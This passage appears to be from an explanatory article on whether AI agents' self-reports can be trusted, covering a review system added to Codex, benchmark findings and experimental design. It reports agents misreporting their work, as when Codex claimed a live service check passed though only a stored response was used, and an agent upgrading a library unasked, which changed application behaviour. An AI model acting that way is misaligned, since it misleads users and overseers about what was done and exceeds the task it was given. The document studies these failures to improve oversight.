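### A claim linked to an observation

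Sun and colleagues also added a review system to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The system makes the agent inspect code and records before reporting a result. They tried it on five tasks adapted from documented failures, running each task once with the system and once without.

In one task, Codex had to speed up a series of experiments and then verify that the program could still reach an outside online service. The program could reuse a stored response from an earlier request, and the supplied checks accepted both stored and new responses. The table paraphrases the two reports.

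| | Ordinary report | Report after inspecting the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Verification of the service passed | The checks passed, but the live connection is unverified |
| Observation behind it | Four out of four checks passed | The response came from storage, and the program made no live requests |

Both reports rest on true observations, but only the second report's observation shows whether the program contacted the service. The ordinary report gave the location of the record that would have exposed the mistake. A link makes a claim easier to check, but someone still has to follow it and judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The review led Codex to correct its claim, but Codex didn't make a live request to find out whether the connection worked.

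The evidence should also come from somewhere other than the agent's own expectations. Zeng and colleagues found that failing agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, while successful agents more often compared the result with an independent reference. In one failed run, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, and the upgrade changed how an application handled two web requests. In a successful run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed the change. In both runs, the agent could have linked the statement "All tests pass" to a real test result.

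The claim that the card holder fits twelve cards could link to the line on the product page that gives its capacity. A program can confirm that the line exists, and a customer can see whether it says twelve cards or twelve centimetres. If the agent can't supply a link, it should report the capacity as unknown. The agent's reasons for choosing the card holder can't be linked to a source in this way.

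The timing of an agent's disclosure also matters. In another of the five tasks, Codex had to choose a setting for a classifier without knowing whether the user cared more about accuracy or about finding every positive case. Without the review system, it assumed accuracy and explained this in its final report, after delivering a setting that found only a third of the positive cases. With the system, it asked first, and the user also chose accuracy. Asking didn't necessarily change the result, but it let the user make the decision.

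This system prompts a review when the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out. It also prompts one before the final response if, for example, a tool has failed, the agent has made at least ten tool calls or it has worked for five minutes. This should take less time and computation than reviewing every action, although Sun and colleagues don't report how much of either the reviews took.

### Logs without a comparison group

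To tell whether asking agents for reports makes any difference, a developer needs similar runs in which nobody asked for them. For example, agents asked for reports might correct 55% of the errors about which they state a doubt. The desktop agents in Duan and colleagues' logs corrected the same share of all their errors, so that figure alone wouldn't show that the request helped.

Patterns within a log can mislead in the same way. Agents that corrected all their errors completed more tasks, but easy tasks may make both corrections and success more likely. Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents learn from the first correction, but some types of error may be easy to correct every time.

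Logs chosen for their failures also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Sun and colleagues' real sessions include only choices that a user objected to, so a reviewer that does well on the benchmark might still overlook the choices that users never noticed.

Sun and colleagues' five paired tasks include a comparison, but one run of each kind is too few because agents' results vary so much. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon completed the whole chain of requests in 10% of its attempts but completed 28% of the chains at least once in four attempts. A fair test of asking agents to state reasons, alternatives and uncertainties would run the same tasks many times, randomly assign each run to include or omit that instruction, and measure success by the final state of the files or the store, not by the agents' reports.
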